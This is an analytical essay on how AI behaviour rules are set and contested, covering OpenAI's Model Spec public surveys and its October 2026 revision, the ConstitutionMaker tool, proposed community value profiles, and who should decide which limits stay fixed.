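OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people and says the company wants much broader public input. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

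These participants each read five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't write or vote on rules. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

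The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems. If it counts pairs of answers, random rankings would match participants' rankings about half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Its rankings might have matched those of many participants even if the Model Spec had been worse.

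OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal review then decided which proposals to adopt.

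OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.

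Many participants wanted larger changes than this clarification. They favoured letting the model tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but postponed the change until it had done more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) concludes that OpenAI kept final authority.

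OpenAI had said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the top-level rules of February 2025, one of which forbids helping with targeted manipulation of political views. The request for tailored political content was close to what that rule forbids, so it had little chance of being adopted, however many people supported it.

### The October 2026 revision

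In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was investing in public feedback of this kind. On 29 October, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

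The order of authority has changed little. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the red lines unchanged. Only the Model Spec can contain top-level rules, now called "root". Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and cues from the context can override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

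For example, the model should normally treat a question objectively but can take a side when a user asks. A student can get a one-sided speech for a debate but can't change the default for the rest of the class. The order also has no level for a community, so a patients' association that wants different defaults for its members would have to build its own application and act as the developer.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI is seeking these comments on a document that is already in force.

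Students at six universities may have had a more direct role. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (September 2026) describes how these universities let students help make rules for AI. That could mean anything from a binding vote to a consultation, although the headline puts students "in charge". The exercise also concerned university policy, and students can help decide when a university uses a chatbot without influencing how the chatbot's developer trains it.

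### Rules from one user or one community

ConstitutionMaker, an interactive tool by Petridis and colleagues, helps a person write rules for a chatbot without needing others to agree. The user gives feedback on the chatbot's answers, and the tool helps turn it into principles for the chatbot's prompt, the instructions it works from. Suppose someone building a travel chatbot dislikes an answer that lists 12 hotels. The complaint "too many choices" could become the rule "Suggest no more than three hotels, and give a reason for each." Unlike a correction within one conversation, this rule can apply to later conversations that use the same prompt.

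A rule like this is specific and easy to change, and its author can see from the next few answers whether it works. Other people don't have to agree to it because it applies to only one chatbot. But if that chatbot serves the public, its users are subject to rules they didn't help write.

According to *C3AI*, Petridis and colleagues did not train a model on the principles or test how well those principles would steer a trained model. Their tool helps people write rules, but their work does not show what those rules would do in a process like Anthropic's.

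Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes that communities write "value profiles" that software can read, as an option between personal rules and a national vote. Users would choose which profiles to switch on. Someone might use a profile for scientific discussion in their news feed and a family-friendly one in a group chat. A profile for fair commerce could require software that designs web pages to make cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up.

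Members who disagreed with their community's profile could copy it, change it and start a new community, as programmers do with open-source software. If two of a user's profiles conflicted, the application would flag the conflict and apply a strategy fixed in advance. All profiles would have to comply with common "meta-rules" based on human rights, law and widely accepted ethical norms. These meta-rules would have to be approved through a broad democratic process.

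The subscription rule is a convenient example because anyone can count the steps, but most values are harder to put into a form software can apply. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain text, including constitutions and the Model Spec, has too little structure for a system to reason reliably about values. As a result, the paper says, automated moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. It calls for representations that capture why people hold a value, but accepts that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

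Mayer also acknowledges that communities could become isolated from one another, wealthy groups could dominate small ones, and bad actors could infiltrate a community or publish manipulative profiles. Users would have to manage all these profiles, though several of the studies above found that many people don't want to organise or adjust much themselves.

| Design | What exists | Where the rules come from | Who has the final say |
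|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | A model trained for research in 2023 | Statements and votes from about 1,000 Americans | The researchers, using a published formula |
| OpenAI's survey | One round, with changes to the Model Spec | Rankings by about 1,000 people | OpenAI |
| ConstitutionMaker | A research tool | One user's feedback | The user, within the model's limits |
| Community value profiles | A proposal with no working system | Communities | The user, within the meta-rules |

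### Who should decide what is fixed?

All four designs fix some things that the user can't change, and the disagreement is mainly over how much should be fixed and who chooses it.

The best reason for firm limits is that a user's choice can harm someone outside the conversation. A campaign manager who wants messages tailored to frightened voters may be happy with the result, but the voters haven't agreed to it. A vote among users wouldn't fix this, because the people harmed may be outnumbered or absent. Without limits, a group could also write a profile that tells a model to harass the group's opponents. Even Mayer, who wants to give communities far more power than OpenAI does, makes the meta-rules non-negotiable.

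Surveys can also miss harms that appear only at scale. OpenAI's participants judged one prompt at a time, and a persuasive letter to one voter may look harmless even though ten million different letters could affect an election. OpenAI's reason for refusing a request for such a letter seems sound.

The case against leaving this to companies is that they have interests besides safety. OpenAI states that its internal review weighed the public's preferences alongside safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical constraints on deployment. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these decided a particular case.

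OpenAI also decides what counts as a limit, a default or a matter of style. In the October revision, it retired much of what it called style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that this included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as style. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and reporting side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, although it made no practical difference according to an AI model he consulted.

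*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) describes a similar problem with news feeds. Daly could choose which stories to read but didn't know why they had appeared. A user who can adjust a hundred defaults still has no influence over which settings the company makes adjustable. Daly also notes that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI.

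Legislators could set some of the limits instead, but *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) points out that in the United States, regulating the contents of such documents raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

The two cases are compatible. Some limits should hold whatever a user or community wants, but that doesn't mean the developer alone should decide where they lie. A reasonable division would let users change what mainly affects themselves, such as tone or length. Communities could set defaults for spaces their members share, provided people can leave. Limits that protect outsiders would stay fixed during use, but the developer would have to explain them and let people outside the company challenge them. No division of powers will settle in advance the difficult cases, where people disagree about whether anyone else is affected.

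### Could participants dispute how their input was used?

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers published the anonymised votes and the code they used to create the list of principles. Participants who remembered their own statement could look for it, recalculate its score and see whether it was too low for inclusion. But the published method includes no step for participants to review the finished list or appeal against a moderator's decision. Participants also could not tell whether a principle on the list had any effect, because nobody measured how well the model followed it.

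OpenAI also published its data, but its participants would find it harder to trace their influence because a ranking doesn't state a rule. Someone might rank a cautious answer first because it was cautious or because it was short, and their written explanation may not make clear which. OpenAI accepts that the only way to be sure is to ask people directly about the proposed change and its effects on the model. It did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misinterpreted them.

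OpenAI's October 2026 request for comments lets anyone object, including people who took part in 2025. Contestability as defined here also requires a response that can change the outcome, which depends on whether OpenAI answers objections and revises the text when they are right.

Going back to the participants would take fairly little work. A developer could show them each draft rule with answers written before and after the change, ask whether the rule matches what they meant, and publish its reasons when it rejects their corrections. The person who wanted the AI to report illegal activity, for instance, might have settled for one that tells users how to report a crime themselves.
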